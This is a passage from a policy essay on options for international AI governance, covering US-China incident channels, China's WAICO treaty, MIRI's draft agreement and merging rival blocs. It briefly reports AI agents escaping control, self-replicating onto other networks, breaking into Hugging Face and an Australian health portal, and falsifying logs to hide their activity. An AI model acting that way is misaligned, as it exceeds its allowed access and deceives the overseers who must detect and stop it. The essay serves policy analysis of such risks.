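An opponent of the allies-first option can point to WAICO. If China had refused to join in 2024, when O'Keefe, Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their plans, it would have had no comparable organization of its own. It now has one, so w, as used above, has gone up. Amodei's entente also relied on isolating its adversaries, which is harder now that dozens of governments have signed an agreement with China.

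Supporters can reply that WAICO can't give China what it would most want from an allied agency, because it can't supply TSMC's chips, open Western markets, or oblige American developers to report accidents and accept limits. China could also belong to both bodies, since WAICO's tasks don't conflict with inspecting frontier developers. As for the other signatories, O'Keefe expected in 2024 that his framework would have to compete with Chinese offers of technological aid, so he wanted poorer countries to help design its benefits from the beginning.

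The reply works if the founders actually offer China chips, access to markets and limits on American companies. Washington has offered none of these in return for membership of any organization, and Amodei would withhold the chips. WAICO is probably already a better deal for Beijing than a seat and little else, since it gives China a headquarters and the status of a founder without foreign inspectors.

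## The case for starting with an agreement between the United States and China alone

Under a bilateral core, the United States and China would write the first rules between themselves, so neither would have to accept a text the other had already finished. They could begin with something small, such as a promise to warn each other of accidents, then add stricter duties and invite other countries to join. The two governments have taken a few steps toward this since 2023, but so far they have agreed to little more than further talks and an emergency hotline.

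### Why two governments might succeed where thirty would not

American and Chinese companies build nearly all frontier models, so an agreement between two governments could cover most of the systems that matter.

Two governments also seem likely to finish negotiating sooner than a larger group. If each government has a 95 percent chance of accepting a given clause, independently of the others, two governments will both accept it about 90 percent of the time, and thirty will all accept it about 21 percent.

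This exaggerates the advantage of leaving out the other parties, because the United States and China would be the hardest to satisfy at a conference of any size. If each of them has a 40 percent chance of accepting the clause and each of the other twenty-eight has a 99 percent chance, the two agree 16 percent of the time and all thirty agree 12 percent of the time.

A better argument is that two governments can make trades that thirty can't. They can exchange looser chip restrictions for inspections without consulting a third country, and they can keep a draft secret until it is finished. Enforcement is simpler too. In a large group, each member would rather leave it to others to punish a member that cheats. With two members, the injured party knows that nobody else will act, and it can suspend its own side of the bargain.

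Beijing also has reason to like a treaty with Washington because it would give China equal status with the United States, which a reserved seat in an allied agency would not. The Los Angeles Times supplement *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, which gives Beijing's account of the September 2026 summit, reports that Foreign Minister Wang Yi defined reciprocity to mean that neither country stands above the other.

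Supporters also expect other countries to join whatever the two accept. Climate policy offers an encouraging precedent. In November 2014 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced their countries' emissions targets together, and thirteen months later nearly 200 parties adopted the Paris Agreement. But Paris was easy to join because each country chose its own target. An AI agreement with a common limit on training would impose more on countries that joined later, and the United States and China would need some of them to join quickly. Any rule about chips, for example, would depend on Taiwan and the Netherlands.

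### The talks from 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, where their governments held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI. Xi and his foreign minister appeared serious about wanting an emergency channel, according to the Los Angeles Times, and they authorized a diplomatic effort for the following year.

Talks between the United States and China began badly in Geneva in May 2024. A large American delegation arrived with high hopes, but four people who attended told a newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thinks Chinese officials naturally suspect a trap when Americans propose to limit any capability. The Americans had come to discuss accidents rather than the chip restrictions that the Chinese wanted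 to discuss, and limiting the talks to two countries did not help them agree on a subject.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The Los Angeles Times describes the agreement more broadly, as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control altogether. Under the narrower wording, either country could still use AI to detect a missile launch or recommend a response. The promise did not require either government to open a facility or give up a product, which probably explains why they could make it six months after Geneva.

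Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue but that they didn't seem particularly interested. They changed their minds in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at breaking into computer systems, alarmed both governments. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a senior American official told reporters that the White House wanted a channel of communication but had not decided how formal it should be.

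The two governments described the result of that visit differently. China's foreign ministry announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" intended particularly to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists on technology ties between the two countries saw uncertain promise in the new channels.

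The September summit in Washington produced more definite commitments. Officials who met in New York beforehand had discussed early warnings of potential threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The White House fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announces the dialogue, the incident reporting channel and another exchange by November. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists the same items. The main difference is that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI".

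Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts saw no major breakthrough in the summit but thought its working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

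Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the AI dialogue within the existing trade talks and have already held a first session, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both are senior officials who meet often and can reach their presidents, but they now have to deal with AI accidents alongside tariffs and farm purchases. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That will be hard when the same two men handle the wider economic dispute and the current trade truce runs out on 10 January.

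Bessent gave the fullest American description of the AI dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). They would also open a direct line for serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) reported that he did not say whether the line was working yet. A week later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

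Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip restrictions. Xi told Trump that the two countries should ensure that AI "remains under human control", according to a Xinhua passage quoted in Rediff (2026). The passage does not single out weapons.

Bessent's account is more specific. The day after the meeting, he told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He also described the promise more narrowly, as a ban on AI acting autonomously in "major military actions". The narrower promise would perhaps allow a drone to choose its own target if a person had ordered the operation, but the broader one would not.

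According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks contains the promise. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it would work. The promise is therefore weaker evidence of agreement than the Lima statement, although it covers more kinds of weapon. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump said both leaders want regulations, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Shenzhen against global regulation.

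The two presidents can try again at the G20 summit in Miami, which Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. Washington has narrowed the agenda and has not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who were already describing the summit in those terms in July. AI is one of three main topics, but NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes a program focused on innovation and deregulation. Miami would therefore be a convenient place for Trump and Xi to name the people who will answer the incident line, but it would be hard to recruit other countries to a set of rules there.

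### How an incident channel would work

Suppose a Chinese company is testing an AI agent, and the agent escapes and starts copying itself onto the computers of an American electricity supplier. The supplier's engineers see an intrusion from Chinese IP addresses. Unless somebody tells them otherwise, they may take it for an attack by the Chinese state.

Beijing itself must first learn of the accident. This requires a law or an order that obliges the developer to report within hours, and a developer that knows what has happened. The developer may have trouble finding out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a Reuters report carried by VOA. The reporting deadline should therefore run from when a company suspects an escape, since proof may take days, and the rule should protect a company that raises a false alarm.

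Officials then check the report against a threshold. Paul Triolo, the consultant who described the need for domestic reporting, suggests one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. That trigger would catch the Ohio case early, but it might also produce so many alerts that the other country stopped reading them. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a narrower focus on serious harm, which would produce fewer alerts, but some would arrive after the power had failed.

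A sensible rule might require the United States and China to alert each other whenever an agent is out of its developer's control and has reached a system in the other country. They could report lesser intrusions in a monthly summary. They would also have to decide whether to report an escape that stays within one country's borders but could spread.

Deliberate attacks need different treatment, and Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates them from accidents and unexpected behavior during research. A government won't announce its own attack, but it might use the line to deny responsibility or to warn that criminals had obtained a dangerous model. Such a warning would be relevant to the concern Bessent raised in May about non-state actors.

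The alert next has to reach a person who can act on it. Each country would need a contact point staffed around the clock, with engineers who understand the message and a quick way to reach the president's office. Triolo thinks existing AI safety institutions could host the staff. The duty to answer matters as much as the equipment. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had lines for such calls.

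A useful first message would be short, giving the time of the escape, the kind of system, the addresses it was using, the targets seen so far, and what the developer was doing to stop it. The other side would acknowledge the message, warn the electricity supplier and report back what it found. Neither government should have to admit fault in the first hour, because lawyers would hold up every alert if it did.

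Each side will also worry about what the other does with the information. An alert that explains how an agent broke in could teach the receiving intelligence service to do the same, or help a rival company copy the agent. It might become evidence for new sanctions. Triolo believes a channel could remain useful during tension, but that whether it lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

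The United States and China could limit the first message of an alert to what a defender needs, such as network addresses and signs of intrusion, and leave out the model's weights and training methods. A written agreement could also bar both governments from using an alert for espionage or as grounds for penalties. Nobody could fully enforce this ban, but a government that broke it would probably receive fewer alerts afterwards.

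This arrangement is modest, and people who know the relationship well doubt that the two countries will agree to much more soon. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship will allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, so neither side wants to concede much.

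### What would turn the channel into an agency

To turn an incident line into an agency, Washington and Beijing would have to add at least the following:

- A written agreement that defines frontier AI and a serious incident.
- A joint secretariat whose engineers work for both governments, with a budget that neither can cut off in the middle of a quarrel.
- The right to ask questions after an alert and, for the worst incidents, to investigate together.
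- A way to settle disagreements. With two members, any vote can end one to one, so they would need outside experts to break ties on technical questions, or a list of duties that apply unless both agree to lift them.
- Terms on which other countries can join, and the votes they would then have.

The exchange on testing that Bessent described would be a natural place to begin. Each government could run an agreed set of tests on its own companies' models and send the other a summary, without giving foreigners access to any weights. A few rounds would give the secretariat something to assess. Limits and inspections would come much later, if at all.

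The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that has long warned of extinction from AI, has published the most detailed plan for halting work toward superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), by Aaron Scher and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop this work until people know how to do it safely, while leaving current, safe applications in use.

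The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the figure in China's draft export controls. Outside estimates put even GPT-4, released in 2023, well above the ban's threshold. Developers could carry out runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only under monitoring. Anyone who owns more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in a facility that the coalition monitors. An ordinary H100 server holds eight, so the rule would cover a university with three servers.

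Members would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect, because a cap on computing power loses its effect if better algorithms achieve the same result with less of it.

A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, check how their owners use them and review the thresholds as methods improve. Other countries would join by accepting the same limits on training, chips and research. They would have a strong reason to join, because the draft allows members to take "protective actions" against any state, inside or outside the coalition, that tries to build superintelligence.

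MIRI's draft answers many questions that the 2026 talks have left open, including which training runs are forbidden and who checks compliance. It also concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Neither government has since announced a limit on training runs of any size. The draft is most useful as a description of what a bilateral agreement could become if one or more severe accidents persuaded both governments that continuing was worse than stopping.

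### The complaint that two powers would rule the rest

MIRI's rule about 16 chips also shows why other countries might object to a pact between the two powers. A laboratory in Brazil would have to register its servers because of a threshold that Brazilian officials had no part in choosing, set by the two states whose companies had created the danger. Washington and Beijing might also exempt things they both wanted to keep, such as military systems or mass surveillance, and trade away other countries' interests to reach a deal. Taiwan would have particular reason to fear what an American president might concede to get China to sign.

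Even the incident line could leave other governments uninformed. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal, Australia's government most needed a warning. A line between only Washington and Beijing would not have obliged either government to provide one.

Defenders of a two-country agreement can answer that most countries would be worse off if the United States and China kept racing. An agreement that limits only American and Chinese developers restrains the world's strongest companies and takes nothing from countries such as Brazil. This answer works for incident alerts and for limits the two powers accept for themselves, but it fails once they regulate computers in other countries. Those countries then have a fair claim to a vote.

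The two governments could address part of the complaint without giving up much. They could promise to pass an alert to any third country that an escaped system had reached. They could also set a date for a conference at which new members may amend the thresholds, so that the first text does not become permanent by default. Beijing would have its own reason to want such a conference. It tells developing countries that the UN should have the central role in governing AI, and a private arrangement with Washington would make that claim harder to believe.

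### The risk that the pact ends with one leader's term

Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that he thought the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", The Straits Times reported. He meant it as a compliment, but it also points to the risk that good relations may depend on the two men staying in power. Trump has two years left in office, while Xi has no fixed term limit. William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are already signaling that the new Congress will press for stricter chip controls.

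A change of president has already interrupted the dialogue that Biden and Xi began. It lapsed for about a year and a half after Lima, even though Sullivan had asked his successors to continue it. The Trump administration returned to the idea when Mythos made the danger look real, and a new president might do the same after another shock. But if an incident line closed for eighteen months, it might be unavailable when an incident occurred.

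Engineers on duty and a published procedure would help an agreement survive a change of administration, because the new administration would have to decide to end them, while summit talks could simply lapse. Bessent's military pledge has no staff or agreed text, so it would be easy to forget.

Bringing in other countries would probably help more. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, and the agreement still exists because nearly everyone else stayed. A two-country pact ends if either member leaves. Anyone who wants to start with Washington and Beijing therefore has a reason to admit a third and fourth member early, preferably before January 2029, even if adding them slows the next round of bargaining.

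## China's own organization and the case for two blocs that merge later

While American and Chinese officials were arranging their talks, China was also founding its own organization, WAICO. It has 38 signatories, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia, and could in principle become one side of a two-bloc system. US-aligned governments would regulate their own developers, China and its partners would regulate theirs, and the two blocs would merge their institutions once their rules were similar enough. But WAICO mainly offers training and access to technology, so it would be a poor match for an agency that carries out inspections.

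### From a statement of principles to a treaty

WAICO grew out of the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles that Xi announced in October 2023. The initiative called on countries to respect each other's sovereignty, test AI systems according to their level of risk, and keep AI under human control. It opposed exclusive groups that hold back other countries' progress and supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

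Premier Li Qiang proposed a new organization at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, as China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) reported. China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan at the same conference. The plan promised to help developing countries use AI, and called for risk testing and for governments to share information about threats. According to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*, the foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said the organization would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

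By the following summer the emphasis had moved to development. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists training and access as WAICO's first priority, followed by matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and then supporting the UN. WAICO operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026), although the 2023 initiative had sought an institution through the UN.

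Twenty-nine states signed the agreement on 16 July 2026. Dominica followed on 30 July and seven more countries the next day, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The list below groups Russia with Asia, as SESEC does.

| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (16) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
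| Africa (13) | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean (5) | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe (3) | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

A Chinese science-exchange body estimates that these 37 countries have nearly half the world's population and territory. Based on national population figures, their share of the world's population appears closer to two-fifths, and China alone accounts for more than 40 percent of the group's people.

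The absentees have most of the world's money and computing power. Besides the G7 and EU countries, they include South Korea, Australia, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *WAICO emerges* (Hárs, 2026) attributes the EU's absence to its AI Act, which takes a different approach to regulation, and India's partly to its hostility to Pakistan, which did sign. That hostility can't be the whole reason, because both countries belong to the Shanghai Cooperation Organization. Hárs is also surprised that only ten African countries signed on the first day, given China's influence on the continent.

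China is still recruiting members for its organization. In October it invited the European Commission to join, according to Zerkalo.az's *Китай предложил ЕС присоединиться к альянсу в сфере ИИ*, but the EU had already joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans a vast expansion, mostly in the Global South.

In early November China became the first signatory to ratify the agreement, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. It needs three ratifications to take effect. Klerk.ru reports that it took effect on 26 November, but gives the same date for Russia's decree of acceptance and names no third country, so it is unclear whether the treaty is in force. The members held their first summit in Beijing that month.

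### What the charter provides

An account of the agreement by the international lawyer Konstantinos Magliveras, Magliveras (2026), together with SESEC's summary, gives its main terms:

- Aims. WAICO is to widen access to AI, expand cooperation, create a non-discriminatory environment for development and address risks. It may deal only with civilian AI.
- Bodies. A Council of the member states makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups.
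- Membership. Any state may apply, and the Council approves applications. The charter sets no conditions. The Council can also grant observer status to other states and to intergovernmental organizations.
- Money. Members pay according to a scale borrowed from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. With the Council's approval, WAICO may also take money from companies and individuals.
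- Withdrawal. A member can leave after giving at least a year's notice.

Two-thirds of WAICO's members make a quorum, and they decide by consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can adopt a decision. With 38 members, 26 could meet and 18 could adopt a decision. (Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough in a body of 29, but it would take 14, because two-thirds of the 20 members needed for a quorum is slightly more than 13.) If only three countries had ratified, two could hold a meeting, and both would have to agree unless one abstained. Magliveras worries that WAICO would then effectively be a bilateral arrangement.

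So China has no veto in its own organization. This is weak evidence against the fear that Beijing would insist on a veto anywhere it helped write the rules. The evidence is weak because China risks little by being outvoted at WAICO. Many of the other members hope for Chinese technology or have borrowed from China, and none of WAICO's listed functions involves inspecting a Chinese company.

### Whether WAICO has any power over frontier AI

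WAICO comes closest to regulating through a clause that gives it the task of aligning and coordinating members' AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards. Before the signing, a post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, proposed a much stronger WAICO, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with authority to monitor compliance. The signatories did not give it that authority, and the charter doesn't require developers to report accidents or limit the size of training runs.

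Magliveras thinks WAICO might eventually produce legally binding principles without another treaty. But China is the only member with companies near the frontier, so binding rules on frontier models would apply almost entirely to Chinese developers. Beijing is unlikely to let 37 other governments regulate them, and most of those governments joined for other reasons.

The announced projects are modest and have little to do with frontier risk. Xi promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, new cooperation centers with regional groups such as the African Union, and an AI weather-warning system in 30 countries, according to Caixin Global. If WAICO's other members split all the training places evenly, each would get about 27 a year. Cambodia's prime minister asked for better access to advanced models and computing power, and Kazakhstan's president offered to host a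 regional office.

According to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, the Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute, a Chinese body, expects WAICO to coordinate how countries classify the risks of large models and to help them respond to cross-border AI attacks. Both would be useful functions for an AI agency, and the Council could start on them by setting up a working group. For now, though, WAICO is mainly a body for training and technology access.

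The civilian clause, which WAICO's members agreed to, also leaves out military AI. At the Beijing summit, an Iranian official condemned the military use of AI and asked the world to take it seriously, Tehran Times reported, but WAICO can't do much about his complaint.

### China's case for WAICO and the critics' reply

China presents WAICO as an answer to unequal access to AI. In a speech carried by BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference*, Xi said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In Beijing's view, a few rich countries have the chips and the best models and are now also writing the rules. The Zhongjiao institute adds that China treats development as a human right in the digital era and gives away models such as Qwen without political conditions. WAICO is also supposed to help carry out the UN's Global Digital Compact,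 a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

The complaint about exclusion is fair, as the UN advisory body's count of AI initiatives showed, and a government that belongs to none of those initiatives loses little by joining WAICO. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China portrays itself as speaking for developing countries left behind in the AI race. China has also been helping Southeast Asian countries build their skills.

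Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that institutions gain influence by training officials, convening governments and setting technical standards. He expects WAICO to make China's approach, including state control of information, seem normal, and he expects its members to promote it in more important forums.

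Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, thinks Chinese norms may spread through infrastructure and models more than through documents. Suppose a health ministry in Senegal sends its engineers to a course in Shanghai. They come home, build a system on a free Chinese model, and write purchasing rules around the tests they learned on the course. Senegal would then be using Chinese standards without a vote in its parliament or an order from WAICO.

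This could happen, but WAICO is too new for anyone to know whether it will. Blablová herself thinks WAICO mostly brings together projects China was already running with individual countries. The appeal of free models may also fade if Beijing goes ahead with the export controls it proposed in October.

The criticism matters more for civil liberties than for catastrophic risk. A test for dangerous capabilities should be judged on its quality, whichever country wrote it, so a good one from Shanghai is worth adopting. Blablová notes that some leading Chinese models have been easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. If WAICO pushed Chinese companies to test more rigorously, people in every country that uses their models would benefit.

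### The argument for parallel blocs

No well-known plan sets out the case for parallel blocs as fully as Cullen O'Keefe set out his allied framework, but parts of the argument appear in several places.

The case for starting with two blocs begins with legal authority. Chinese officials can already enter a Chinese data center and order changes, while a foreign inspector would need a treaty first. American officials have the same authority over American companies. Each bloc can therefore adopt the rules it is ready to enforce without waiting for a charter conference that might fail.

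The two blocs would then work together on particular problems. Bennett School's *Moving Beyond Competition* (2026), a Cambridge policy paper based on 714 documents from the UN, the WTO, the OECD and NATO, favors cooperation in specific domains over comprehensive agreement on principles. It expects practical achievements in one domain to make further progress possible. The Zhongjiao institute, though it regards the American and Chinese approaches as fundamentally different, lists six areas in which they could still cooperate:

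- extremely dangerous AI, such as models that help make bioweapons, and autonomous lethal weapons
- cross-border digital crime
- civilian technical standards
- training in developing countries
- data security and privacy
- research on climate and public health

The institute thinks research on climate and health would be easier because rivalry is weaker there. However, the blocs need to make progress on dangerous models if they are to merge their rules on frontier AI. A joint flood forecast would build some goodwill, but neither side would learn from it how the other tests whether a model can help with bioweapons.

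WAICO's charter allows such links because its Council can admit intergovernmental organizations as observers. An allied agency could attend WAICO's meetings without its members joining WAICO, and could offer WAICO observer status in return. Kenya already connects the two sides. It was an initial member of the network of national AI institutes and signed the WAICO agreement on the first day. It could, for instance, host a joint test of an open-weight model.

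Supporters expect that after some years of joint work, the remaining differences would be small enough for the blocs to merge. Until then, a dispute between the United States and China would interrupt that work without shutting down either bloc's institutions.

One serious problem with the plan is that companies would keep racing until the merger, because neither government is likely to accept severe limits alone. Parallel blocs could manage tests and incident reports but probably not a cap on training. If the danger arrives within a few years, a merger in ten years would be too late.

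The other problem is that the two blocs' institutions don't match. China's regulators, rather than WAICO, control Chinese developers. On the American side, neither Pax Silica nor the network of institutes can give companies orders. Merging the existing bodies would produce a larger organization that still couldn't regulate frontier AI. To build a common regime, the governments would have to align their national laws and create an inspectorate, which neither bloc has.

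### What a merger would require

Before merging, the blocs would need compatible definitions. China's draft export controls and California's 2025 law on frontier AI both use a threshold of 10^26 training operations, while the EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would exceed the EU's threshold but not China's or California's. The blocs would also have to count operations in the same way, for instance by deciding whether to include those used to refine a model after its initial training.

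Next, each bloc would have to accept the other's test results. This is called mutual recognition, and it saves a developer from repeating the same test in every market. In Shanghai, António Guterres called for something similar, mutually recognized standards on model testing, risk identification and liability.

Laboratories could prepare by testing the same open-weight model separately and comparing results. Suppose a laboratory in London gets the model to answer 30 of 100 dangerous requests and one in Shanghai gets it to answer only 5. The engineers would have to find out whether the Shanghai team used weaker prompts, gave up sooner or defined a dangerous answer differently. After several rounds in which both laboratories got similar results, each side might trust the other's tests on open models. Closed models would be harder because the foreign laboratory couldn't check the result without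 the developer's help.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that countries are less willing to trust one another's evaluations as the stakes rise. About thirty countries, not including China, accept one another's security certificates under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, but mostly for the less demanding levels of evaluation. An American official who won't rely on a foreign certificate for sensitive equipment is unlikely to accept one for an AI model that might help design a pathogen.

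Voting would cause another dispute. If an allied agency with 30 members merged with WAICO's 38 and the new body kept WAICO's two-thirds rule, a decision would need 46 of the 68 votes with everyone voting. Either group could block the other, and neither could win alone. If WAICO had grown to 70 members before the merger, a decision would need 67 of 100 votes, and its members could outvote the allies on everything. Beijing would therefore have an incentive to recruit as many countries as possible before merger talks began.

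The allies would probably demand weighted votes. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* gives an encouraging example in ITER, the international fusion project, which includes both the United States and China. The EU has 45 percent of the votes there, other individual members have about 10 percent each, and many issues require unanimity. The International Seabed Authority, by contrast, doesn't weight its votes and failed to bring in the United States. If an AI agency weighted votes by computing power, the two leading countries would dominate, and Brazil or Kenya would have little reason to give up an equal vote at WAICO.

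The headquarters would be easier to settle, because an organization can have more than one. Training could stay in Shanghai while inspectors worked from Geneva. The allies would be reluctant to store confidential test results in China, and China would be reluctant to store them in London. The merged body would also need stricter funding rules than WAICO has, since an inspectorate shouldn't take donations from the companies it inspects.

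Membership may be the hardest question. WAICO sets no conditions for joining, so a merger would bring in Russia, Iran and Belarus along with China. A president who could persuade Congress to accept China might still fail to persuade it to accept Iran. It would be simpler to admit China to a separate agency and leave WAICO as it is.

### Whether the two bodies would become rivals

People who expect the blocs to harden can cite the recruiting that has already begun. TNW reports that at the UN dialogue in July, the United States argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while China offered its cheap open models as a public good. UA.News relays a description of WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica. None of WAICO's first 37 signatories is among the Pax Silica members mentioned earlier, such as Japan, Singapore and Qatar.

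Rivalry could also grow without anyone choosing it. Each organization will hire staff whose jobs depend on its survival, and its members will train officials and buy equipment to suit its standards. After ten years, changing standards could mean replacing software in thousands of hospitals and ministries, so the differences would be more expensive to remove than today.

On the other hand, the members have reasons to avoid a complete split. Brazil and Indonesia have applied to join the OECD, and Serbia wants to join the EU. Such governments would rather take training from China and keep their access to Western markets than choose between them. The US–China dialogue and incident channel also give the two leading powers a way to cooperate outside both groups.

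China's development banks suggest an outcome between merger and open rivalry. Hárs cites the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China founded when Western governments would not give up their leading positions in the older financial institutions. The new bank opened in 2016 and was soon financing projects jointly with the World Bank. The two have cooperated since then without merging or trying to close each other. Cooperation on AI would probably be more limited, because it is harder for regulators to share secrets than for banks to share a project.

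WAICO seems most likely to remain a separate organization that does some joint work with US-aligned bodies. If it keeps to training, it will have few conflicts with an agency for frontier AI and little reason to merge with one. Serious rivalry would be more likely if its working groups wrote tests and thresholds for frontier models that conflicted with the allies'.

### Whether China would still accept a place elsewhere

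Founding WAICO has probably made China less willing to join an allied agency on terms others wrote. China is a founder of WAICO and hosts its headquarters in Shanghai, and it would look like a latecomer in any other agency. It has also told 37 governments that a few rich countries should not set the rules for everyone. China would find it difficult to explain to them why it had signed a charter written mainly by the G7, unless they could join too or the allied agency's founders reopened the text.

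But the same history gives little reason to think that China would refuse to help draft the agency's terms. Hárs describes Beijing as consistently working through existing organizations where it can gain influence and creating new ones where it can't. China stayed in the World Bank after founding its own bank, and it could likewise belong to both WAICO and an agency that inspected frontier developers. It might also be more willing to let another country host the agency's headquarters now that it has WAICO's in Shanghai.

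If Beijing demanded a veto in the new agency, the founders could also point out that it had accepted decisions by a two-thirds majority in WAICO's charter. Chinese diplomats would answer, with some justice, that WAICO can't send inspectors into Chinese data centers. They would still have to explain why the rule they recommended to 37 other countries was unsuitable for China.

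## Whether a regime without China could contain catastrophic risk

Critics say an agency limited to allies would be futile, because a company outside its reach could still build a system that causes a catastrophe. Whether they are right depends partly on the kind of catastrophe and how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

### Which disasters need China inside

Loss of control means an AI system acts against its developer's wishes and nobody can stop it. Rules to prevent this must apply to the developer before the accident happens. An agency without China would cover the American companies, which usually develop new capabilities first, so the first such accident will most likely happen at one of them. But the agency could do nothing about a Chinese laboratory that built a similar system some months later.

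Misuse by third parties is harder to contain without China. A terrorist group that wants help with a pathogen will choose whichever capable model refuses least, so strict rules for closed American models achieve little once an open-weight Chinese model can do the same work. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested several open-weight models, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor users, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an open-weight model from Z.ai. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model never refused to help on ten tasks that involved writing software attacks, and that it answered sensitive biology questions more often than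 the American models did.

Still, this danger could shrink even if China doesn't join an agency. The Chinese government may decide for its own reasons to keep the weights of powerful models inside the country. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) whether foreigners should be able to download their models. Members of an allied agency can also protect the likely targets, for example by fixing vulnerable software or requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

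A conflict between states might begin because one government fears that its rival is about to gain a decisive military advantage from AI. Rules that bind only one of the two can't remove that fear, and they may increase it if the other side thinks the agency exists to keep it behind. The argument that an agency without China would be futile is therefore strongest for this risk. But the two governments could reduce the risk without sharing an agency, through a bilateral treaty or by deterring each other.

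### How far China trails

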